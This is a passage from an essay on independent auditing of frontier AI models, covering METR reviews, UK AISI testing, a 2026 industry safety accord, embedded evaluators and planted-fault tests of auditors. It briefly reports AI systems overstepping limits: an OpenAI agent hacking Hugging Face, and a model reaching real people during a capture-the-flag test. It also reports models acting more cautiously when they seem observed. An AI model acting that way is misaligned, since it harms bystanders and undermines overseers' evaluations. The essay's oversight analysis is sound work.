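Universities also have rivals that can already see information AI companies withhold from the public. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. For this review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because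 the models were not yet capable enough. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made small changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. The review contained real criticism, so it had some value despite the veto. But if Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known that a review existed.

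METR had better terms just over two weeks later for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether they mattered to the findings. METR again judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

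Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any power it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with a close personal tie to an audit client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

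Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. METR takes no money from frontier companies, so its problem here is a personal tie, while a commercial auditor's is usually payment from the company it audits.

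Another advantage of government institutes is that they test models themselves. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic gives to few outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute ran a capture-the-flag exercise 43 times with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had left internet access on, so the report embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, but the institute still published it.

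The American government is doing more of this work too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the British arrangements, these depend on the companies' consent.

The table applies the four kinds of independence from Bourdieu's section of the argument to each possible judge of a closed model.

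| Judge | Money | Access | Agenda | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Usually independent, unless a donor has a stake | Public product only, without the company's consent | Strong, apart from what funders prefer | Secure for tenured staff, weak for students |
| METR | No frontier company funding | Depends on the company | Its own, within an agreed scope | Weak, since staff move to and from companies |
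| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly the state | Depends on the company | Its own, within the government's priorities | Companies are likely future employers |
| Commercial auditor | The company under audit pays | Set by contract | The contract fixes the scope | Hopes for repeat business |

Universities, METR, the British institute and commercial auditors all lack independent access to closed models. Universities are the strongest at setting their own agenda, while METR and the British institute have the deepest knowledge. Commercial auditors appear weakest, but their profession has long experience of recording exactly what they checked and what they did not.

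### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed an AI safety agreement with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement calls for controls on dangerous behaviour, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee everything. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it created no legal duty.

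The companies later agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes a promise to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so they may hire auditors a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

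Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs an assurance company that would profit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. A company could choose a university as its auditor, but it could also choose a firm that had helped design its controls.

So far no university seems to be a leading candidate. Curi's list of possibilities includes METR, the defence contractor Booz Allen, rival AI companies and the programmer John Carmack. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, who modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

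OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's choices for the first round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI presents this work as meeting its commitments under the accord. He thinks well of the four but considers the terms weaker than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

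The four will do different jobs. METR will look for bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an audit in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months, about 520 working days in all. A professor limited to 13 days of outside work a quarter could give about 17 days in that time, so it would take 30 professors to match the team. Under the terms of the audit, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms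 the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

A doctoral student could not easily work under those rules, because she has to publish a thesis that her examiners can check. An audit also has to happen when the company is ready to train or release a model, regardless of the teaching calendar. And an auditor may be sued if other people rely on its opinion and the opinion is wrong, a risk that university lawyers would not want.

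A university could still set up a separate laboratory with permanent professional staff. Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded mainly by the US Defense Department. Since 1988 its computer emergency team has handled reports of security flaws, including many it had to keep secret until the manufacturer had a fix. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory does classified work away from the main campus. A similar laboratory could audit AI models full-time, but it could not be ready by 31 December. Most of its staff would not be professors, and it would need secure public funding to be more independent than METR.

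Individual academics can get involved sooner by working through other organisations. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, leads Transluce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, has audited about 30 AI companies, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In both cases, the auditing uses the academic's expertise, but the university isn't responsible for the conclusions.

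### Checking the evaluators instead

If universities are poorly placed to audit frontier models, they could check the auditors' work. They would have plenty to check, because there is no agreement on what a rigorous audit involves. Even the academics Krywko interviewed disagreed about basic points. Chiodo thinks auditors should sample a model's ordinary use, where nothing indicates to the model that it is being tested. Steinhardt replied that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Chiodo also argued that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would make a proper audit far larger than any yet attempted.

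A good study of methods can help every auditor. In August 2026 Transluce kept the task the same but changed who the user appeared to be. Models gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but it suggests that an evaluator using an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does, a problem that an academic with an ordinary subscription would not have.

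Universities could also test the evaluators. Medical laboratories are regularly tested with samples whose contents the sender already knows. An academic group could do the same by training hidden faults into copies of an open-weight model and asking METR, Apollo and commercial auditors to find them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a small exercise of this kind in 2025, giving a model a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed.

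Making 20 faulty models would cost about $7,200 in computing at the fine-tuning prices used earlier. If an evaluator found 16 of the 20 faults, its success rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 56 to 94 percent. A test of this size could expose a very poor evaluator but could not rank two good ones. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, and evaluators could practise for this test as developers do for theirs.

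This work suits universities because it needs no company's permission, rivals can repeat it, and the results stay useful after a developer replaces its model. It would also help define the auditor qualifications that Desai identifies as missing, because a regulator could require auditors to pass such a test before signing an opinion.

A check on methods still can't establish whether a particular audit was right. Nobody outside can rerun METR's October review, because the evidence is in Anthropic's private report. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. This helps a little, since academics could compare those statements across companies and show which questions no auditor had been allowed to ask. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that goes further, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI judging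 whether the company's own alignment tests catch deception and manipulation. The pilot is also a check on methods, but it requires inside access.

Universities also cannot assume that someone else will study everything that can be learned from a released model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. But some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, appear only after months of use by ordinary people. An evaluator inside the company is unlikely to find those before release, and university researchers found some of them in experiments on sycophancy without inside access.

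The field is small, which limits how independent the checkers would be. Nikola Jurkovic helped write the first AI Agent Index and then worked on METR's review, and a Berkeley group that graded Transluce would be judging a colleague. A scheme for testing evaluators would therefore need several universities, preferably in different countries, so that none grades an organisation its own staff lead or advise.
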